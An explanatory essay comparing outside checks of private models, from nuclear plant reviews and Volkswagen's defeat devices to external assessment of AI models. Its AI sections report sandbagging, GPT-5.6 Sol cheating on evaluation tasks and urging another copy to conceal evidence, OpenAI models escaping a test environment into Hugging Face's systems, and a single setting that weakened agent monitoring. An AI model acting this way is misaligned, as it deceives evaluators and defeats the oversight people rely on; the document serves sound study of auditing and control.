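INPO defends confidentiality by arguing that staff will admit mistakes to a colleague from another plant if the admission won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. This is believable, and US plants did become much more reliable. Automatic emergency shutdowns per reactor fell from around seven in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. But the NRC also tightened its rules over those years and operators gained experience, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

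Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, is the best evidence both for and against confidential criticism. The NRC shut it down in March 1987 after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticized the plant for years, but only in private, so people living nearby had no way of knowing. In early 1988 INPO's president wrote to the owner's directors that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and the owner's top executives soon left. INPO's confidential criticism didn't work until the NRC had acted, but it was then blunt enough to force out the people in charge.

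Confidential review makes sense as an addition to public inspection. The NRC has its own inspectors based at every US nuclear plant and publishes their reports, so the public doesn't depend on INPO's. An industry that adopted confidential review without such inspectors would be asking for much more trust. At a minimum, the regulator should see the full confidential reports, and the public should learn of any serious problem the company hasn't fixed by an agreed date.

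### Locked models of solar and battery equipment

Grid operators have to rely on models whose makers keep the contents secret. Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, which an inverter converts into the alternating current that the grid uses. Physics largely determines how a traditional generator, a heavy spinning machine, responds to a short circuit, so engineers can model it from a few measurements. But an inverter's software determines, within a fraction of a second, whether the inverter keeps supplying power, pauses or disconnects.

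Before a new plant connects, the grid operator simulates how it would respond to many kinds of fault. Manufacturers don't want rivals to copy their control software, so they often supply it as a compiled file that the operator can run but can't read. A compiled model built from the product's real code may be more accurate than the open, generic models that engineers can inspect. But only the manufacturer can explain an odd result, and the plant may have different settings or newer software than the model.

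Several disturbances have shown how wrong the models can be. In August 2016 a wildfire in southern California caused short circuits on transmission lines, and the grid lost nearly 1,200 megawatts of solar power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the US grid, attributed about 700 megawatts of the loss to inverters that misread the distorted signal as a fall in frequency to below 57 hertz, when the true frequency stayed above 59.8 hertz. Planners' models had not predicted that inverters would do this.

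Six weeks later, storms damaged power lines in South Australia and caused a series of voltage dips. Several wind farms, which also use inverters, had software that limited how many dips in quick succession the turbines would ride through. When the turbines reached that limit, the farms cut their output by 456 megawatts, and almost the whole state lost power. The market operator hadn't known about the limit because the models it had received left it out, so running them could not have revealed it.

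Texas had two similar events near Odessa. A fault at a gas-fired plant in May 2021 caused solar farms up to 200 miles away to lose more than 1,100 megawatts, and another fault in June 2022 cut solar output by about 1,700 megawatts. NERC found that the plants' models often couldn't reproduce what had happened, partly because they left out protective settings that made the inverters disconnect.

Some of these models could have passed a standard test, in which the owner changes the voltage by perhaps 2% and compares the plant's response with the model's. This test provides little evidence of the model's accuracy during a fault that cuts the voltage by 80%, when different parts of the software take over. Nobody wants to cause a fault that large on a working grid to check. Carmakers that cheated on emissions tests deliberately exploited a similar gap between test and road conditions.

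NERC's long-standing rules require owners of larger plants to check their models against recorded behavior at least every ten years, but software updates can change the equipment much sooner. The rules also require planners to compare simulations of the whole system with real events at least every two years. In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write stricter rules for inverters, to take full effect by 2030.

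The resulting model standard, which NERC completed in 2025, separates two checks. In verification, the owner confirms that the model's structure and settings match the installed equipment, which should catch an outdated file. In validation, the owner compares the model's output with measurements from tests or real disturbances. For faults too severe to stage at the plant, the manufacturer can test the inverter in a laboratory and show that the model responds the same way. Another new standard requires plants to install the recorders needed to determine afterwards what an inverter did.

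NERC also issued its most serious type of alert in May 2025, listing steps that owners of these plants should take to improve their equipment and models. Owners had to reply to the alert, but NERC can't fine them for not taking the steps.

With good recordings, a grid operator can check a locked model much as a bank supervisor backtests a trading model. The operator has far fewer chances to do this, because severe faults are rare and each one tests only the plants close enough to be affected. An operator that finds a mismatch still needs the manufacturer's help to fix it.

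### Shell's oil reserves

An oil company's proved reserves are the oil and gas that it is reasonably certain it can extract profitably under current conditions. Investors use the figure to judge how long the company can keep producing, but the estimate depends on the company's own surveys and engineering models, and it may take decades to learn whether it was accurate.

In January 2004 Shell cut its reported reserves by 3.9 billion barrels, or about 20%. Further cuts brought the total reduction to 4.47 billion barrels. Shell had reported that from 1998 to 2002 it found or bought enough new reserves to replace everything it produced. By the corrected figures, it replaced about 80% of what it produced.

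Some managers had known of a problem for years. In November 2003 the head of exploration and production, Walter van de Vijver, wrote to the chairman, Philip Watts, that he was "sick and tired about lying" about the reserves. Both men lost their jobs the following March. Shell later paid $120 million to the US securities regulator and £17 million to the UK's, without admitting the US regulator's findings.

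Shell's reserves auditor was a retired Shell engineer who worked part-time, covered Shell's operations worldwide almost alone, and visited each business about once every four years. He reported to the managers whose figures he was checking. US rules have since required companies to describe the qualifications of the person who oversees their reserve estimates, but they still don't require an outside audit.

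## How much of a model an assessor is allowed to see

Shell's reserves auditor had too little time to check much, but he could look at the company's data. Most outsiders who test AI systems can only send them prompts and read the replies. In 2026 a few assessors got much more access, although the developers still decided how much.

### Seven levels of access

Suppose a developer claims that its AI model won't help anyone make a biological weapon. Anyone can ask the public product for help and see whether it refuses. This is a fair test of what a customer gets, including any filters, but the developer may change the product the next day or suspend the account of someone who keeps asking.

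With a black-box interface, an assessor can send thousands of prompts to one fixed version of the model, sometimes before its release, and measure how often it fails. If one prompt in 1,000 gets a dangerous answer, trying 100 prompts gives about a 10% chance of seeing one, and trying 5,000 gives a 99% chance.

If a model refuses every request, the assessor can't tell whether it is unable to answer or its safeguards are blocking the answer. To find out, the assessor needs a version without safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how biology experts tried their own scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, and scored how useful its guidance was.

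Even a helpful-only model might do badly on purpose if it recognizes a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and assessors who can read the full text may find a plan to fail. OpenAI gave several of the groups testing GPT-5 this kind of access. Such a plan is strong evidence of sandbagging, but finding none is weaker evidence against it, since the model may not have written everything down.

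White-box access lets the assessor inspect and modify the model's internals. The assessor can retrain the model slightly to see whether a hidden ability appears, or study its internal activity for signs of information that its outputs leave out.

None of this shows how the company trained the model, or which tests it ran but left out of its report, but documents and staff can. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, Anthropic shared unredacted internal material, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. But Anthropic chose the material, and an outsider had few ways to check whether staff worked as they described.

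An embedded assessor can find flaws that outside testing would miss. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a pilot in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors AI agents at work there. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' activity, so it was much less likely to check what they did. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Prompting the model from outside would not have revealed it, because the flaw was in the monitoring system.

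Deeper access doesn't replace the simpler kinds. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. She says the software around a model can let a weak model outperform a stronger one, so an assessor who studies only the model could badly underestimate the finished product.

### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

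*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues for deeper access, mainly because black-box testers find only the failures that their own prompts happen to trigger.

Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one particular three-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are 125 trillion possible phrases, and an assessor who can only query the model would need about 4,000 years to test them all at 1,000 a second. An assessor with the model's parameters can start from any phrase and estimate how much each single-word change would raise the chance of a bad answer. One calculation ranks all 150,000 changes, so the assessor tests the most promising few and repeats the process from the best of them. This search can still fail, because a phrase that is almost right may have no effect.

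Black-box testers can't study the parts of a system separately. They may not know whether a filter blocked a dangerous request or the model refused it, which matters if someone later finds a way around the filter. When they find a failure, they often can't tell what caused it, so the developer may block that one prompt without fixing the cause. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning the training data, code, documents and internal test results that explain how the developer built the system.

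Assessors need deeper access mainly to conclude that a model is safe. If a black-box tester gets the model to write working instructions for a weapon, the tester doesn't need to see the model's parameters to know there's a problem. Even with deeper access, the tools for reading a model's internal activity often give ambiguous results.

Some white-box tests are also too expensive for outsiders to run. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose parameters anyone can download, OpenAI retrained them to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve. It asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work, because few organizations have the necessary computers and skills. OpenAI changed its final procedure in response to their comments and published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations. This is a sensible compromise, but the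 reviewers still had to trust that OpenAI had run the experiments as it described.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor must take on trust. At AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1), the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. They considered this the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026 and recommend it as a minimum for all developers of frontier AI.

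Brundage and colleagues set AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It requires more non-public information than AAL-1 and less reliance on the company's statements, and the auditor looks at risks across the whole company. At AAL-3 the auditor accepts even less without checking, and at AAL-4 the auditor can rule out any deception by the company that would materially change the conclusions. They thought neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was technically or organizationally feasible yet.

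An auditor might read 10,000 records of what a company's AI agents did and find nothing wrong. At AAL-1, the auditor might accept the company's word that the records are complete. At AAL-2, the auditor might take the records directly from the system that stores them and ask several employees how it works. AAL-4, the top level, is very hard to reach because the auditor would also need to know that nobody had deleted records beforehand or run agents on computers that keep no records.

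### Florida's inspections of hurricane models

Florida has inspected private models on site for decades. After Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers in 1992, others turned to catastrophe models, which simulate many thousands of years of storms and add up the damage. If the simulated losses on one house come to $40 million over 50,000 years, the average is $800 a year, and the insurer includes that in the premium. A model that overstated the damage by a quarter would add $200 a year to the premium. Severe hurricanes, like reactor accidents, are too rare for the homeowner to prove the error by waiting to compare the model with actual losses.

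In 1995 the state created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to judge hurricane loss models. The law that governs it, *Fla. Stat. 627.0628*, encourages insurers to use sophisticated models but requires rates that are neither excessive nor inadequate. The commission publishes standards, and a modeling company submits documents to show that its model meets them. The company must fix any deficiencies in those documents before the inspectors come.

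The inspectors belong to the commission's professional team. The commission's 2015 report lists statisticians, structural engineers, a coastal engineer, a meteorologist, hydrologists, an actuary and a computer scientist. The team needs this range of expertise because an error could be in the simulated storms, the damage to buildings, the insurance calculations or the code. The commission's *Professional Team Report* (2023) records a four-day visit to Florida International University, whose public hurricane model goes through the same process as the private ones.

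The team can examine source code, data and other trade secrets at the company's offices, but the secret material stays with the company. If commission members need to discuss it, they hold a closed session, which the law exempts from Florida's public meeting rules. They then decide in a public session whether to accept the model.

The commission's 2023 rules also bar modeling companies from contacting commission members or the professional team directly outside the reviews, and bar the team from contacting the companies. This makes private lobbying harder, but it also rules out informal conversations that can help an inspector decide where to look.

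Florida insurers can't use a model to justify their hurricane rates unless it meets every standard, but a company can revise a rejected model and try again. PropertyCasualty360 (2007) reports that Risk Management Solutions (RMS) withdrew a new version of its model for adjustments after the team said it would not meet the standards. RMS complained that the commission wasn't adapting to newer methods of prediction. The complaint could be fair even if the commission was right to be strict, since rules that stop a company from choosing convenient assumptions can also delay better science.

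AI developers could copy the visits fairly easily, but the standards would be harder because nobody has agreed on the requirements a safe AI model must meet. The commission revises its standards about every two years, while AI developers release new models every few months.

### What AI developers allowed in 2026

The year's first large exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), involved four rival companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the full reasoning text, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public details it could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report covering the industry. Until a company had approved those details, it could drop out without anyone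 announcing it.

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

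The incident strengthened the case for letting assessors work inside the developer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access.

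Anthropic began embedding outside evaluators in the company in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company understands. Six METR employees have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do. They used this access to write METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access.

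OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced agreements with four organizations, each with its own subject:

- Apollo Research is looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them, and will test whether their written reasoning would give such attempts away.
- Goodfire, which specializes in interpreting what happens inside models, is analyzing their internal activity during training.
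- METR is examining misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practices tasks and gets scores for its performance.
- Transluce is reviewing whether OpenAI's own tests catch behavior such as deception.

The table sets these arrangements beside the earlier ones.

| Arrangement | Systems and information seen | Duration | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
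| METR at four developers | Most capable internal models, reasoning text, information on internal use and monitoring | Four-week window, February–March | Companies could leave silently |
| METR at Anthropic, pilot | Part of the agent-monitoring system | Three weeks in March | One assessor |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Material on the Hugging Face incident | Six days, July–August | No queries to the model involved |
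| METR at Anthropic, embedded | Internal tools, with access like that of Anthropic's risk teams | Ongoing since October | Six assessors; Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected released and unreleased models, training versions and data, monitoring systems | Four months | Six assessors; talks mainly with pre-approved staff |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity | Ongoing collaboration | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
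| METR at OpenAI, embedded | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Two assessments planned | First one covers only that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests; past transcripts | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI decides on requests for more |

OpenAI's agreements fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts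 Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can talk in any depth, which might well deter an employee with a serious concern.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI appears to be walking back Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

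The agreements still allow assessors much more than OpenAI's policy did a year earlier, which by default let them see only models meant for release. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it has access to. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo, too, can publicly explain the limits on its work. A list of refused requests is useful in the same way as a list of missing safety tests.

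### Why developers limit access

Theft is a serious worry because someone who steals a model's parameters, also called its weights, can train away its safeguards as well as copy the product. Assessors need to run tests on the weights, but they can do so without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that runs the assessor's analysis on the developer's computers and returns only the results. Charnock and colleagues describe similar precautions in other fields. In US patent cases, experts read a company's source code on the company's own secured computers, and European bank inspectors work in a lockable room with read-only access to the bank's systems.

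Working on site can also be safer than working remotely, because remote testers need login details that a hacker might steal. But it exposes assessors to more secrets, including in conversations they overhear, and developers can't take that knowledge back. Developers can require assessors to wait before joining a competitor. A developer's own employees may be free to move immediately, so Charnock and colleagues argue that an assessor under strict terms could be a smaller risk than an employee.

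Cost is a weaker objection for the developer, because vetting a handful of people, giving them laptops and finding engineers to answer their questions is much like hiring new staff. The burden on assessors is probably greater, since few organizations can do this work and anyone who spends four months inside one company isn't testing other companies' models during that time.

An assessment can also delay a release, particularly if lawyers have to negotiate access from the beginning. A standing arrangement avoids most of that delay, and it means the assessors already know the systems when something goes wrong. Incidents cause delays too. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident "temporarily slowed model development" and was very costly.

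Developers have a better complaint about fairness. A company that lets assessors in may face bad publicity or lawsuits over what they find, while a more secretive rival avoids both. Charnock and colleagues worry that this could discourage developers from taking part or giving much access. That's a good reason to require every developer to give assessors the same access, but it doesn't justify giving assessors less access overall.

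### The comparison with bank examiners

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work alongside employees in some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

Gyges is right that federal bank examiners have more power than METR. US law lets examiners investigate all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank can't dismiss them or restrict them to approved employees, and their regulator can order it to change its practices. METR can ask questions and publish what it learns, subject to redactions. Publication gives METR some influence, because Anthropic would be embarrassed if METR announced that the company had ended its access. Bank examiners' reports, by contrast, normally stay secret.

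Examiners with legal power can still look in the wrong place. JPMorgan had dozens of resident federal examiners in early 2012, when the positions behind its London Whale losses were growing. A US Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that the bank had left data on those positions out of its routine reports, and that the examiners hadn't noticed that some monthly reports had stopped arriving. Six METR employees at Anthropic could easily miss something similar, especially since they can't compel anyone to answer.

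Florida's hurricane team is in some ways a closer comparison. Its members are outside specialists who visit for a few days. A modeling company can refuse to let them in, but Florida insurers then can't use its model to set hurricane rates. As of early December 2026, an AI developer that turned METR away could still sell its models. Anthropic has set itself a December 15 deadline to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their access, funding and independence.

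## What tests of a private model can and cannot show

Even with full access, an assessor can test only a tiny share of the situations a model will meet in use. A model that passes every test may still fail more often than people expect, and the assessor can calculate how much more with simple arithmetic.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails on an unknown share p of prompts, and an assessor tries n prompts picked at random. The chance that the model passes all of them is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

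(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 such tests, the bound is 1%, because a model that failed more often than that would pass all 300 less than 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 tests without a failure. Even then, a model that answers 10 million prompts a day could fail almost 1,000 times a day.

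*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons, some of whom claimed that their operations had no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without complications can rule out only a complication rate above 5%.

The rule can also reject models that meet the limit. A model that fails once in 20,000 prompts, half the rate that the 1-in-10,000 limit allows, has only a 22% chance of passing all 30,000 tests. An assessor who wants to allow one failure needs about 47,000 tests for the same assurance. The assessor should choose the number of tests in advance, because adding tests until the result looks good invalidates the calculation.

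All of this assumes that the tests are independent and that the chance of failure stays constant, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* points out. Neither assumption holds in practice. If the 30,000 prompts are really 300 scenarios, each reworded 100 times, and the model treats all the rewordings alike, the assessor has in effect run 300 tests and can rule out only a failure rate above 1%. If 1% of real prompts are in a language the assessor didn't test, and the model fails on 5% of those, its overall failure rate is at least 1 in 2,000, whatever the tests found. Attackers are a worse problem, because someone who finds one phrase that makes the model fail can use it every time.

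The assessor also has to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. If an automated grader misses half of a model's failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

Developers can get closer to real use by testing on real conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, replaced the old model's last reply with one from the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used software to grade the result. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. At that rate, an assessor would need around 35,000 typical conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such reply.

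To check the method, OpenAI ran it on the old model, whose real failure rates it could measure. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, which is accurate enough to be useful. But the conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data, and people planning an attack may well refuse. Users might also say different things to the new model. An outsider can't run this test unless the developer shares the conversations.

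### New tests, repeated tests and reviews of the argument

An assessor can run new tests, reproduce the company's own result, or check whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion. A company could call any of these an independent assessment, although they catch different mistakes.

Suppose a developer says that its model is safe because it refused all 300 dangerous requests in a test. An assessor who repeats the same 300 requests can check whether the developer reported the result correctly. An assessor who tries new requests might find a failure the developer never looked for. An assessor who reviews the argument can point out, without running any tests, that 300 refusals are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%.

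METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows what this last kind of work can find. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Most of Anthropic's tests of how well Opus 4.6 could work alone had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

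The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 45%, so the survey could not show that the risk was very low. The sample was also only 16 people. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all had given a clear no, up to 17% of their colleagues could still have disagreed.

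METR also thought the survey's wording might have influenced the answers. Staff read in the opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a risk threshold. Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. People may also be poor judges of how AI affects their work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by 19%.

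Anthropic's reasoning also had a gap. The company argued that the model couldn't fully automate research, but a model that did all the programming, experiments and analysis could greatly speed up AI progress even if people still chose the research direction.

METR's main finding was that the evidence in Anthropic's report didn't justify the conclusion that the risk was very low. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but it relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without a credible account of the model automating a risky field of science. A reader who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss the main finding.

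On April 27, METR gave Anthropic two versions of the review. In the original, METR objected to Anthropic's statement that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. One of the five people Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 people who put the chance below 50% and one missing answer. METR also noted that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements in its report, which slightly overstated the result.

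METR dropped both objections from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct its report, but kept the criticisms of the survey and the reasoning. METR published both versions and recommends reading the original. That was the right choice, since anyone who saw only the updated ratings could think Anthropic had presented its evidence accurately from the beginning.

### The test that Volkswagen's cars recognized

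Reproducing a company's result does not help if the product behaves well only during the test. US regulators measured the exhaust from new car models in a laboratory, where a driver followed a published schedule of speeds that never changed. Each car ran on rollers, so the driver did not need to steer. Volkswagen's software used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running to detect whether the car was being tested. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during tests.

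The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, hoped to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean, and chose cars sold in the US as its example. The tests exposed the cheating, though the researchers weren't looking for it. West Virginia University's CAFEE team ran the tests in the spring of 2013, according to its slides (CAFEE, 2019).

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three cars fitted with portable measuring equipment and driven on Californian highways, city streets and mountain roads. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Scientific American's *The Science behind the Volkswagen Emissions Scandal* identifies this car as a Volkswagen Jetta. Another Volkswagen, a Passat, emitted 5 to 20 times the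 limit.

The same two cars easily passed the official test in the California air regulator's laboratory. The Jetta emitted about half the limit and the Passat just over a third. On the road, the Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much as it did in the laboratory.

The road tests began with warm engines, so the extra pollution from cold engines couldn't explain the gap. Hills were a more plausible explanation, because the third car, a BMW, exceeded the limit about tenfold on mountain roads. But the BMW met the limit on the other routes, while the Jetta exceeded it on every route. One bad result is enough to show that something is wrong, but tests of three cars can't show how common the problem is, and Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the cars they tested.

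The road tests couldn't show why the cars behaved differently. The team submitted its report in May 2014, but Volkswagen engineers didn't admit to California's regulator until September 2015 that they had used a "defeat device". About 590,000 cars in the US had one, and some emitted up to 40 times the limit. The EPA's routine checks of cars already on the road had missed the problem. The agency now screens for defeat devices, and this screening works best if carmakers can't predict the test.

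The problem probably went well beyond one company. The ICCT later examined 1,400 tests that European governments had run under controlled conditions. Emissions were suspiciously high in 85% of the tests on cars built to the Euro 5 standard and in 77% of those on early Euro 6 cars. So many suspicious results suggest that the official test was a poor guide to pollution on the road, though a suspicious result doesn't prove that a car has a defeat device.

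AI models can also behave differently when they detect a test. Krywko reports that newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognized the person they are talking to.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

A model's misbehavior can spoil a measurement even if the assessor catches it. In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI gave METR black-box access to the final model and a "railfree" version, along with the model's full written reasoning. It also provided a setup guide for its coding software and updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

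METR wanted to measure the model's 50% time horizon on software tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A time horizon of ten hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert ten hours, not that the model works for ten hours.

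GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its early submissions to find out what the final tests would check.

The estimate changed enormously depending on how METR counted these attempts:

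| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Testers can count a task on which the model cheated as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out, and none of these methods is clearly right. Suppose the model tries ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on four and fails the other four. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success and 33% if those four tasks are left out. Counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting it as success gives the model credit for exploiting a flaw in the test. Leaving the tasks out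 may also skew the result, because the model may have cheated on the tasks it found hardest, so the remaining six may not be a fair sample.

The small number of long tasks made this worse. METR needs some tasks that a model can't do to see where its success rate drops, and it considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had already solved some of the hardest tasks, and Understanding AI notes that the confidence interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours. Leaving out the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extended to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

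METR therefore said that none of the figures was a robust measurement. Even a robust measurement would apply only to work similar to the tasks tested. METR (2026) found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at its screen, so a model with a ten-hour horizon on software tasks might have a horizon of only 6 to 15 minutes on these.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, which suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion is plausible, but it relies partly on scores that OpenAI reported for its own model. If the model cheated on OpenAI's tests too, those scores have the same weakness.

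METR also found the model's misbehavior somewhat reassuring. OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents such as attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence, which suggested that the monitoring would also catch more dangerous behavior. If a later model seemed much better behaved, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary test before release can't determine whether such a model behaves better or is only avoiding detection, because assessors would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

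### One version at one date

An audit covers one version of a model, with the settings and safeguards it had when the assessor tested it. Later changes can make the conclusion out of date, a problem known as version drift, and the product's name may stay the same. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update to its system card, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT on August 6, while its coding tool Codex kept the July version under the same name. Someone who read METR's evaluation and used ChatGPT after that date would have been using a different version from the one METR tested.

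OpenAI repeated its risk assessments and gave the new version the same ratings as the old one. But in simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of the new version's replies followed OpenAI's policy, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced as ChatGPT's everyday default. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the new version with real users, and said it would investigate the difference.

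Safeguards can also vary between groups of users. The lapse in Anthropic's bioweapon filters on its human-feedback platforms lasted eleven months, according to The Next Web. An assessor who tested the public product during that time could have correctly reported that the filters worked, while about 50,000 people used the models without them. The audit report should therefore state which version, settings and group of users it covers. Outsiders usually have to trust the company to give customers the version the assessor tested, though cryptographic proofs may eventually help.

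A company and its assessor can agree in advance on what will trigger a new assessment. Sensible triggers include further training, a weaker safeguard, new tools or users, and a serious incident. A time limit on the assessment is also useful in case nobody reports a change.

For small updates, the company could rerun a fixed set of prompts and call the assessor back if the results get worse. The set has to be large. If the failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%, a set of 300 prompts will produce about three extra failures, which could easily be chance, while a set of 3,000 will produce about 30, which would be hard to dismiss as chance. The company should also compare each update with the last version the assessor examined. If it compares only with the previous update and allows failures to rise by 10% each time, ten updates could multiply the failure rate by 2.6 without triggering a re-test.

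Another approach is to assess the company at regular intervals, regardless of what it has released. METR's exercise with four developers, for example, covered a fixed four-week period. Such assessments still go out of date between rounds. Anthropic's August risk report covered events only up to July 15, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks even a month is now quite a while. In that August report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", so anyone still relying on the February report had an outdated rating.

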